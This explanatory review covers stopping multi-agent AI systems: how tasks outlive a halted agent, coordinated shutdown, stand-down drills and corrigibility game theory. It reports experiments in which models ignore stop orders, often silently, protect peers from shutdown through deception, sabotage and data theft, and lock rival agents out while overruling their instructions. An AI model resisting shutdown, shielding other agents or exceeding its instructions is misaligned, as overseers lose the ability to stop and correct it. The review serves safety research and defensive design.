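The simplest way for a task to outlive its agent is delegation. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but its subagents keep running unnoticed, and they recommend that interrupting a parent agent also interrupt its subagents. But even a properly cancelled subtask can start other work. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager hands subtasks to agents that operate computers. When it cancels a subtask, the system kills the process, and subtasks that were waiting for the result proceed as if it had arrived. This keeps a job moving when one agent gets stuck at a login page, but it also means that if the manager cancels a subtask because it was doing harm, the subtasks that depended on it still run. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) takes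 a stricter approach. Under its rules, cancelling a goal bars its future effects but isn't evidence that the work is complete, and anyone who wants to resume a cancelled goal must submit a replacement for a full check.

A tool may also finish an action after the agent that requested it has been stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. In every framework, there was at least one way of running a tool that let its action take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the Python frameworks, the tools that carried on were running on a separate worker thread. Tools written in a style that Python can interrupt stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them, but in the JavaScript framework, tools written in the equivalent style carried on. An operator can't tell from the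 stop button which kind of tool is running. The damage is usually limited to the one action in progress.

Pausing a run can leave even more of it active. Five of the frameworks let developers hold an action until a person approves it, but in all five the hold paused only that action's branch of the work, and an action on a parallel branch went ahead. Khan had four models perform three tasks chosen to provoke this, and an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On ordinary customer-service tasks, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower.

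Scheduled jobs and saved instructions remain after an agent's process ends, so a prompt that an agent saves on Monday to run on Friday can still run if the agent is stopped in between. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports a case from the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Stopping the first agent would not have removed the messages, accounts or files.

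Stopping an agent can even start the task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Engineers often set up such signals so that a spare worker can take over from one that has crashed. If an operator kills the agent and does nothing else, the signal stops and the spare worker starts the task.

### Restarts for reliability and restarts by choice

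Engineers build in most of these restarts because networks lose messages and machines crash. But a retry program that only detects a missing worker cannot distinguish a crash from a deliberate halt. Unless it reads a record of the halt, it will restart a worker that the operator stopped.

Some of this machinery also repeats completed work. Khan found that LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning, so any action the step took before the pause happens twice. A step that sent a payment and then asked for approval would send the payment again once a person approved. Three other frameworks save completed work and don't repeat it. Temporal, an engine built to let long jobs survive crashes, also avoided repeating an action, even when Khan forced it to replay a job's whole history. Yet a Temporal task that did not regularly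 check in with the engine still took effect after it was cancelled, so preventing duplicates doesn't prevent late actions. Khan also collected 13 public reports of these kinds of failures. In one, a workflow built with the LlamaIndex framework ran to completion after its user had cancelled it or its time had run out. These reports show that the failures happen outside the laboratory, but not how often.

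Agents can also restart a task themselves. The Jakarta Post's *When AI stops asking permission* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents, in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, exchanged messages through a shared software repository. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and within days the agents had rebuilt the message board by a different route, without any engineer having configured the restart. The episode is evidence of persistence, but it doesn't show whether agents would defy an order to stop, because the outage was not such an order.

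Agent B's restart of the bank's payments was partly configured and partly the agent's own decision, since staff had set up B's standing job but B chose to write K. A restart that an engineer configured appears in a settings file or a schedule, where an operator can find it and switch it off in advance. But an agent's decision to restart work doesn't appear anywhere until the agent acts on it, so the system has to compare each new request to start work with a record of halted tasks, or block the action at the tool that would carry it out.

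### Counting unanswered messages

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) studied a version of this problem in a network where one machine, called the root, starts a job and any machine that receives a message can pass subtasks on to others. The root has to find out when all of the work is over, even though no machine observes the whole network.

Their solution requires one acknowledgement for every message. Each machine, or node, keeps two counts. C is the number of messages it has received and not yet acknowledged, and D is the number it has sent that other nodes have not yet acknowledged. The procedure works as follows:

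1. The root sends the first messages, and its D rises by one for each.
2. Any other node can send messages only while its own C is above zero, so no node starts work unprompted.
3. A node with several messages to acknowledge can acknowledge all but one of them at any time. It sends the last acknowledgement only when its D is zero and it has nothing more to send.
4. That last acknowledgement goes to the node whose message first drew it into the job.
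5. When the root's D returns to zero, the root declares the job finished.

The proof depends on the fourth rule. If each node that still has a count above zero is linked to the node that first drew it into the job, the links form a tree with the root at its base, and each link stands for at least one unacknowledged message. As long as any node is still involved, at least one link leads out of the root, so the root's D is at least 1 and the root can't declare the end too early. It also won't wait forever, because once the work is over, the remaining acknowledgements reach it in a limited number of steps.

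In the bank's case, the root is the program that submits jobs, and the queue counts as a node because it hands work to agents. The table lists D, the number of unacknowledged messages each node has sent.

| Event | Root | Queue | Agent A | Agent B | Agents at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job J enters the queue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Agent A takes J and sends a payment to the tool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
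| The operator halts A, and the acknowledgements for its work return | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Agent B takes J and sends K to the tool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| K finishes and the queue closes J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

After the halt, every agent is idle, so a monitor that looked only at agents would report that everything had stopped. The root's count is still 1 because the queue still has J to send, and anyone who checked the count then would have learned that the halt was incomplete. But the count doesn't prevent K. If nobody intervenes, it reaches zero only after 240 customers have received their money twice. Somebody has to withdraw J from the queue to bring the count to zero sooner.

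The guarantee depends on assumptions that agent systems often break. The algorithm assumes that a node's final acknowledgement means the node and everything it started are done. If a queue acknowledged J as soon as J arrived, the root's count would fall to zero while the job was still waiting. The algorithm also covers only jobs in which each node sends a finite number of messages. A payment run that repeats every night never ends, so its count stays above zero until somebody deletes the schedule. An agent that an operator has killed can't acknowledge anything, so the harness has to do it once the agent's own requests are settled. Otherwise the root will wait forever.

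Those last two failures err on the safe side, since the root keeps reporting unfinished work. Unrecorded work causes the root to report that everything has finished when it hasn't. Suppose agent A saves a list of customers to a shared file before it stops, somebody withdraws J, and all acknowledgements return. The root's count is zero. The next morning agent B opens the file and pays everyone on the list. The algorithm missed this work because no counted message passed from A to B. Zhu and Wang raise the same objection to using termination detection on agents. Every process can be idle while a timer, a stored credential or a half-completed operation at an outside company can still lead to further action. A process can also rightly stay busy after a task has stopped if it is working on something else.

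### Coordinated shutdown in order

Lu, a researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, proposes coordinated shutdown, which means stopping an agent together with all the work it delegated, scheduled or left able to restart. The proposal is for safety tests, in which developers may deliberately relax some safeguards, but the bank's problem has the same form. It requires a record of the work each agent starts or delegates, including schedules and permissions, that the agents cannot alter. Lu fixes the order of the steps only where the wrong order would set off new work or interrupt a necessary service. The same reasoning suggests a full sequence:

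1. Find the related work. A program called the shutdown controller uses the records to list everything connected with the task. At the bank, the list contains agent A's run, any payments waiting at the payment tool, the entry for J in the queue, and agent B's standing instruction to clear open jobs.
2. Disable whatever could restart it. The controller marks J as halted and tells the queue not to offer it to B. It switches off automatic retries and any program that would replace A when A's regular signal stops. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops.
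3. Revoke access. The controller withdraws the permissions that the bank issued for J, so that a copy it has missed cannot use them.
4. Cancel running and pending tasks. The controller ends agent A's process and removes the payments waiting at the tool. If B has already created K, the controller cancels K as well.
5. Look for anything left. An independent verifier searches for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.

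A drawback of this order is that agent A continues to pay customers during the first two steps. At the bank this does no harm, because A is paying people who are owed money. If every further action were harmful, the payment tool could first refuse all requests from J, which would make the remaining steps less urgent.

The verifier must not rely on the shutdown controller's account of its own work, so Lu protects the criteria and supporting records from changes by the agents and the software being checked. The verifier's task is also easier than theirs, because it can check whether a process is running or a credential still works without knowing how to resend 400 payments. At the bank, it would try J's credential, search the queue for J and its copies, and look for payments made after the halt.

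But a verifier that inspects services one at a time can miss work that moves between them. Zhu and Wang describe one service that reports it has nothing to send just before it sends a message, and another that reports it has received nothing just before that message arrives. Both reports are true, but the work continues. Zhu and Wang propose first installing a fence, a rule at each tool that rejects any action relying on the withdrawn permission. The inspection then has to match every recorded handover with a receipt. It can conclude that the permission can no longer lead to a new action, that it still can, or that the evidence is insufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, the stop can't be counted as successful just because more time has passed.

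Zhu and Wang tested the parts separately, using an action that was already scheduled when the operator intervened. Cancellation alone did not stop the action in either trial. Withdrawing the original permission at its source stopped anyone from issuing new permissions under it, but the scheduled action still went through. Adding a fence at the tool led it to reject the action in all four trials, including one with a restart and one with a process that held out-of-date information. The actions were harmless records on a local test system, so the trials demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence about whether outside companies would install such fences.

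Khan built a gate outside the framework that holds each action until a decision arrives and rejects actions from cancelled runs. The gate blocked every failure Khan had measured in the six real frameworks, and in the 1,200 runs with approval pauses it reduced escaped actions from 215 to zero. It added about a millisecond to each write. The result holds only if every action passes through the gate, which a developer has to ensure separately.

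A fence would not have fully protected the bank. K relied on agent B's permissions, not J's, so a payment tool that rejected only J's permission would have accepted K. Rejecting K as well would have required tracing it back to J, which takes a reliable record of task lineage, meaning which task, agent or person started each task. Without such a record, the bank's protection depends almost entirely on marking J as halted before B finds it.

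### Missing records and irreversible effects

Lu acknowledges that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work. If the bank knew that a copy of J existed but not which job it was, it would have to close the payment tool to everyone to be sure of stopping the copy, which would also delay salaries and rent. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* summarises August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models. Such measures stop unrecorded work, but they also cut off everything else that uses the same connections.

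Shared agents make the choice harder. If an agent works for two departments and only one orders a halt, killing the agent interrupts legitimate work, while leaving it running may let the halted work continue under the other department's permission. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue only if the system formally transfers it, rather than just relabeling it, to a permission that is still valid and sufficient by itself.

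Expiring credentials offer some protection when records fail. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them so that agents do not run forever. If a credential lasts an hour, a forgotten subagent loses its access within the hour unless something renews it. Expiry does not help with an operation that an outside service has already accepted, because the service may never check the credential again.

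Shutting down an agent cannot recall instructions it has already sent to other systems. Gulf News notes that once an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. If the operator had discovered K only after it finished, even a perfect shutdown would have prevented none of the 240 duplicates, and the bank would have had to ask its customers for the money back.

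After a successful halt, 160 customers are still waiting for their money. Before work resumes, Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved information that the system will reuse. Here that means writing a new job with only the 160 remaining names, because J still lists all 400 and reopening it would recreate the original danger.

### The stand-down drill

Few organisations may be able to carry out such a shutdown today. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after exclusions. Where a stop was possible but absent, agent systems mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop. The percentage is only a rough guide because it depends on how the models read incident reports.

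Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations give agents no access to their systems until the agents pass a stand-down drill. In the drill, the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. The proposal requires organisations to test agents while the agents are working as a team.

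Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a stop test for network operators. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a pending supplier notification and a queued account update. The agent's credential has a fixed expiry time, and any task it delegates must inherit the same limits. Halfway through, before the credential expires, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs captured all of it, since a green light on a dashboard does not count as a pass.

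The bank example shows why the whole team has to take part in the drill. If the bank tested agent A alone, A would stop when told to, no further payments would follow, and the bank would record a pass. With agent B on duty and a job of test payments in the queue, the same drill would produce K, and the bank would discover the fault without losing any money. The team should include schedulers, retry programs and any agent that picks up unfinished work, even if it has no direct connection with the agent under test. The drill should also last long enough for them to act, because if B clears the queue once a night, an inspection five minutes after the halt would find nothing wrong.

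Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* says organisations should measure how long it takes to withdraw authority everywhere, and not rely on an average, which can hide occasional long delays. Suppose a tool sends two payments a second, and a halt takes 5 seconds in 19 cases out of 20 but 60 seconds in the other. The average is under 8 seconds, but in one halt out of 20, the tool sends 120 more payments before it stops.

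A few successful drills prove little about rare failures. If the drills are independent and resemble real use, 20 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Drills are best at exposing faults that occur every time, as the bank's fault would have. A new tool, model or permission can introduce another such fault, so the organisation has to repeat the drill after each change.

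### When an abrupt stop does damage

Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt. Suppose a payment program takes money out of one account and then adds it to another. If an operator kills it between the two steps, the money is in neither account. To stop safely, the program should refuse new transfers and either complete or reverse the one in progress. Or suppose an agent controls batteries that supply a town during the evening peak. If its process ends, the batteries might disconnect at once and overload other suppliers, or stay at their last setting until they are empty. An operator needs to know in advance which will happen, and another controller has to be ready to take over.

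Perez compares stopping AI with stopping older machines. Anyone can press the red button on an escalator, though a sudden stop may injure the people on it. A process plant must be shut down in sequence. With agents, many parties share control, and stopping at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but it rarely specifies what a safe state is or who may order the halt. Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume.

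Too much caution about stopping a system can also harm people. In February 2026, passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. Deciding to stop an agent in a payment or power system is harder than pressing a marked button, and IT Brew notes that it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to decide. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise running essential functions without the AI, so that they never have to keep a faulty system on because they depend on it.

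## Whether agents that accept shutdown alone accept it together

Neither agent at the bank resisted the operator. Stopping a task becomes even harder if agents try to keep themselves or each other running. Agents that each stop when told to in individual tests may not do so as a group. Game theory shows one way this can happen, and several experiments in 2026 looked for such behaviour in language models.

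Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it, modify it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the off button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not try to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
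4. Any subagents or successors it creates also respect shutdown commands.
5. As long as nobody shuts it down, it pursues its normal goal.

Without the rule on subagents, an agent could obey an order to stop and leave its work to a subagent that ignores the order. But the rule covers only agents the first agent created. Agent A did not create agent B, so both agents at the bank could have met all five criteria and the bank would still have paid 240 customers twice.

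### The off-switch game with one agent

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch game, an influential argument for corrigibility. In the game, an agent is considering an action but doesn't know whether the person in charge would want it. The agent can bypass the off switch and act at once, turn itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is, they will approve the action when it is good and switch the agent off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent therefore prefers to wait, even without a rule about obedience, because it wants a good result and the person knows whether the action is good.

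The argument weakens if people make mistakes. If the person decides correctly with probability p in either case, waiting is worth 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4, which is more than 2 only if p is above 0.6. If the person is right 55% of the time, waiting is worth 1.5, so the agent does better to act. If the agent were 95% sure that the action was good, the person would have to be right more than 95% of the time for waiting to be better. In this example, an agent defers only to someone who is right more often than the agent expects to be, so an overconfident agent may stop deferring to people whose judgment is better than its own.

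### Two agents and one manager

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether the argument survives when several agents share one overseer. Their model rests on these premises:

- **Choices.** Each agent acts, waits or switches off. All choose at the same moment and cannot communicate.
- **Payoffs.** Everyone, including the human, receives the same actual payoff, so there is no conflict of interest. But the agents may hold different beliefs about what that payoff will be, and each knows what the others believe.
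- **The human.** The human knows the true payoffs but sometimes picks the worse option. Mistakes are rarer when the difference between the options is large.
- **Corrigibility alone.** An agent is individually corrigible if it finds waiting at least as good as acting or switching off when all the other agents are off.
- **Corrigibility together.** The group is corrigible if two conditions hold. "Everyone waits" must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. And in every equilibrium in which agents choose without randomising, each agent must find waiting at least as good as its other options.

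In the main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager has a kill switch for both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%, and the total profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's profit plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The table shows the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

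| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible alone. If agent 2 has scrapped its campaign, agent 1 expects a payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. The same is true of agent 2 if agent 1 has scrapped its campaign.

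With both agents present, the only equilibrium is that both launch, overriding the manager, although both expect a better result if both wait. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41) than by waiting (0.39). Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but once it expects agent 1 to launch, it prefers to launch too (0.10 against 0.03). Agent 1 then still prefers to launch (−0.10 against −0.18).

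An agent that waits for the manager's decision lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The agent launches to prevent this. Neither agent values its own survival or wants to escape control.

### When deference survives in a group

Agrawal and colleagues reduce the problem to a single quantity, the difference an agent's action makes if the other agent acts anyway. Call it z. If both actions together are worth f(u₁, u₂), and agent 2's action alone is worth u₂, then for agent 1

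z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

Agent 1 will wait while agent 2 acts exactly if it would wait in a one-agent game in which its action was worth z. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this requires

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

where β measures how error-prone the human is. In words, the agent defers if it is uncertain enough about the payoff, compared with how often the human makes mistakes.

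If the payoffs add up, then z equals u₁ and the other agent makes no difference. In that case, a group of any size is corrigible if and only if each agent is corrigible on its own. Two agents that pay unrelated customers come close to this case.

With the advertising budget, the agents' effects don't add up in this way. When β = 1, agent 1 alone has a mean of 0.48, just under the limit of 0.5, so it defers. If agent 2 launches anyway, agent 1's campaign changes the result by 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. The expected gain is 0.384, but σ² falls from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16. Agent 1 now has much less to learn from the manager and the same reason to fear a mistake, so it no longer defers.

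Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the guarantee. If running both campaigns earned a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 would move to 0.55 and stop deferring. The term fits agents already near the limit, but an agent with a mean of 0.2 would move only to 0.35 and would still defer. In the budget example, agents further from the limit can fail too. By the same formula, "both launch" is an equilibrium whenever each agent expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other's to lose as much, although either agent alone would defer up to 0.5.

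### How much depends on the premises

The failure occurs only if the human makes mistakes. A manager who knew the true payoffs and never erred would always choose the best option available. Those options include whatever the agent would have done by itself, so waiting could never be worse than acting, however uncertain the agents were. When one option is better by 1, the manager in the example picks it only 73% of the time. That figure would have to rise to about 92% for agent 1 to wait even though agent 2 launches.

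The ban on communication matters too. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waited gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each system expects of the other. Waiting is better if the other system is less than two-thirds likely to act, so a credible promise to wait might be enough to keep both under control. Agrawal and colleagues present the case only as an illustration, because their formal model assumes a shared payoff and the two countries want different things.

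It is also unclear how closely language models resemble the agents in the theoretical model. A language model may not calculate expected payoffs, and a difference of 0.02 is unlikely to determine what it does. The theory shows that tests on single agents cannot guarantee how a group will behave, but it does not show how often real groups fail.

In this game, "act" means overriding the kill switch, so the problem arises only if agents can do that. A gate outside the agents, such as the one Khan built to hold actions until a decision arrives, removes that option, even though both agents might still want to launch without approval.

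### A guarantee for agents that create other agents

Nayebi reaches a more hopeful conclusion about agents that create subagents. Nayebi starts from the result that no agent that maximises a single reward can satisfy all five criteria in every environment where it might resist shutdown, tamper with its own reward or earn reward from a disaster. Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for violating a higher-priority goal.

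This changes the incentive that caused the problem in the advertising example. Agrawal and colleagues' agents wait only if they expect waiting to lead to a better result, so an unreliable manager or an impatient colleague can cause them not to wait. Nayebi's agent is rewarded for the act of waiting, so in the single-round version of the game it waits even if the human often makes mistakes.

For longer tasks, Nayebi assumes that every subagent receives exactly the same five goals as its parent, and derives an upper limit on the probability that the agent will act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step within a fixed number of rounds. The limit allows for some error in the agent's learned goals and in its planning.

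An agent that carries out a long plan is unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. Let γ be the discount factor, the value of a reward one round from now as a fraction of the same reward today, and let M be the sum of the weights on all five goals, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible payoff. In the 2025 version of the theorem, the safety margin for each of three goals must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). The margin for avoiding irreversible effects cannot exceed that goal's weight, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and so less than a quarter of M. Therefore 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below ¼, which requires γ to be below 1/9. That is, the agent must value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward in the present one.

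The limit also grows very quickly with the length of the task, because it contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. If γ is 0.1, this factor exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the theorem gives no useful assurance unless the errors are almost zero. The design could still work well on long tasks in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

An agent of this kind also asks for approval before every action, but the benefit to people depends on someone reliably refusing bad requests. The paid testers in Anthropic's study of coding sessions rarely refused them. A chain that asked its operator to approve thousands of steps would satisfy the first priority but might not be much safer.

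The guarantee also does not extend to agents from elsewhere. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A developer whose agents all come from one design can try to meet the inheritance condition, but a company that connects agents from several suppliers has no parent agent from which they could all inherit their goals.

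### How often single agents ignore an order to stop

Experiments on one agent at a time provide a baseline. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a request to stop inserted into recordings of agents at work. It covered seven models and 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. The study counted a response as non-compliant if the model refused, postponed the shutdown or carried on.

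On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The rates varied widely between models, and the signature had a large effect. The table shows results for the command-line tasks. Its last column comes from a separate test in which Biyani and colleagues hid an unauthorised stop request in the data the agent was reading, so stopping was the mistake.

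| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature available | Ignored a request without a signature | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

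An agent that refuses to stop may be right to reject a false order. When shutdown requests carried no signature, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones, but it also ignored nearly all the planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a request, so an outsider could easily stop it. In a chain, an order to stop may reach an agent as plain text from another agent, which could be mistaken or could be passing on an attacker's message. For subagents to obey real orders and reject false ones, the developer has to give them a way to check where an order came from.

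A valid signature did not always lead to compliance. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had verified the signature. Some models cited unfinished work. Kimi K3, for example, verified one shutdown order and then asked for a delay, citing a repair it had completed but not yet submitted. Such explanations don't establish what caused the behaviour, but they suggest that operators should expect the most non-compliance when a task is nearly done. This happened in the software repairs, where the rate rose from 0.3% early in a session to 1.2% at the end.

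Agents that ignored an order usually continued their task without saying so. In the runs without signatures, 77% of the non-compliant responses contained neither a refusal nor a request for more time. A monitor would catch these cases by checking whether work has stopped, but not by searching messages for refusals.

If each of ten agents in a chain independently has a 3.6% chance of ignoring a shutdown order, there is a 31% chance that at least one will keep running. But copies of one model are unlikely to act independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents running on the same model chose the same name for a new branch of their shared code. If copies also respond alike to shutdown orders, more shutdowns will stop every agent, but those that fail will leave several running.

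### Agents that protect other agents

The presence of other agents can also change what a model does. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Leading models did so through deception, sabotage and data theft, without being told to (Fortune, 2026). The researchers called this behaviour "peer preservation". It was more common when models knew that other models existed in the scenario, according to a second Fortune article (2026). The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to have a drive for self-preservation.

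The clearest comparison between ordinary and group conditions comes from a study by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers placed several agents in an environment that included a mechanism for shutting one of them down, and asked them only to explore it. Across 17 models, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) summarises this as 38% of agents sabotaging their own shutdown, but in etailment's fuller account the figure is a share of runs, and the agents were protecting a partner.

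Because the agents had no job to finish, the wish to complete a task cannot explain the result, as it might in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. Several changes to the scenario made a difference:

| Change to the scenario | Effect on interference |
|---|---|
| More agents | Higher |
| Shutdown appears more final | Higher |
| The agent to be shut down is a stranger | Lower |
| An explicit ban on interfering | Lower, but not zero |
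| Shutdown appears to be routine | Much lower |
| A task unrelated to the shutdown | Almost none |
| A task that itself triggers the shutdown | Higher again |

Of the results in these experiments, the effect of group size comes closest to directly answering the question of corrigibility in groups. The 38.3% is not comparable to the 3.6% from the single-agent tests, because it measures whether agents would let somebody stop a partner, while the single-agent tests measured whether an agent would stop itself. A stricter comparison would give the same model the same job and the same order to stop, and change only the number of other agents present.

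The effect of an unrelated task is reassuring for most deployed chains, since companies rarely run agents with nothing to do. An agent busy resending payments would probably not look for a shutdown mechanism to disable. But the rates rose again when the agents' own task set off the shutdown, so the greatest risk may lie with agents whose job is to supervise or retire other agents. etailment similarly concludes that shutdown becomes less dependable when an organisation delegates it to agents. A shutdown controller does not need to be a language model, and these results are a good reason to use an ordinary program.

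### When agents try to stop each other

Agents can also disrupt a chain by trying to stop one another. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 tests for each of several Claude models, and each test lasted up to four hours. It based the design on behaviour it had observed in real use.

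With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's work, locked each other out of the system and disguised their own programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, either ended when one agent excluded the others by force or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.

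The high rate of truces is less reassuring than it looks, because Anthropic classified runs by how they ended, and in some of them a Mythos 5 agent locked out its rivals before restoring their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating and can be quicker to use force. Some groups of Mythos 5 agents also ended the conflict by holding a contest to decide which language was fastest, after which the losers gave up their assigned tasks. The agents had then overruled two of their three instructions without a person deciding that they should.

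This experiment shows agents treating one another as obstacles when their instructions conflict, but it doesn't measure corrigibility directly because no human ordered a shutdown. Some agents acted early to avoid being shut out, much like those in the cable example, and they often stopped once they had communicated. Agrawal and colleagues' model leaves out communication, and these runs suggest that the omission matters. In practice, an operator may face a process that stopped because another agent killed it, or one that is running again because its owner restored it. Halting one side of a dispute may also leave the other side free to continue.

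### What staged tests can predict about working chains

All these results depend heavily on details of the scenario. In Biyani and colleagues' tests on real developers' sessions, agents failed to comply with a plain request to stop 2.7% of the time, but with a message that the task had been cancelled only 0.3% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with the plain request 18.2% of the time. On the software repairs, non-compliance was highest when agents were warned that they had nearly used up their budget and ordered to stop, and Kimi K3 treated one such warning as a reason to hurry. An average over the six messages that researchers chose is therefore a poor predictor of how agents will respond to a different message. A company would do better to test the exact message that its own stop button sends.

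*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a more general objection to the evidence. In an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, but the paper argues that the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some models resist in some situations from the much stronger claim that future models will resist when the result would be a catastrophe. The newer experiments considerably strengthen the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, since none of them gave the agents reason to believe that continuing would cause a catastrophe.

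Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Biyani and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which models recognised evaluations, and warn that fixed scenarios can leak into training data, which would make them easier to recognise. This could skew results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may comply more readily than it would in real use, or it may act out the role that an obviously staged scenario seems to invite.

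Biyani and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using real developers' sessions. Two other models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Before the stop request, the real sessions averaged 0.43 out of 1, compared with more than 0.9 for the two sets of benchmark tasks. The request raised the real sessions' average to 0.79, so the interruption itself made them look more like tests. But the same judges gave an average of 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from actual use, so by this measure the altered sessions looked no more artificial than real ones. The models under test may still have noticed clues that the judges did not.

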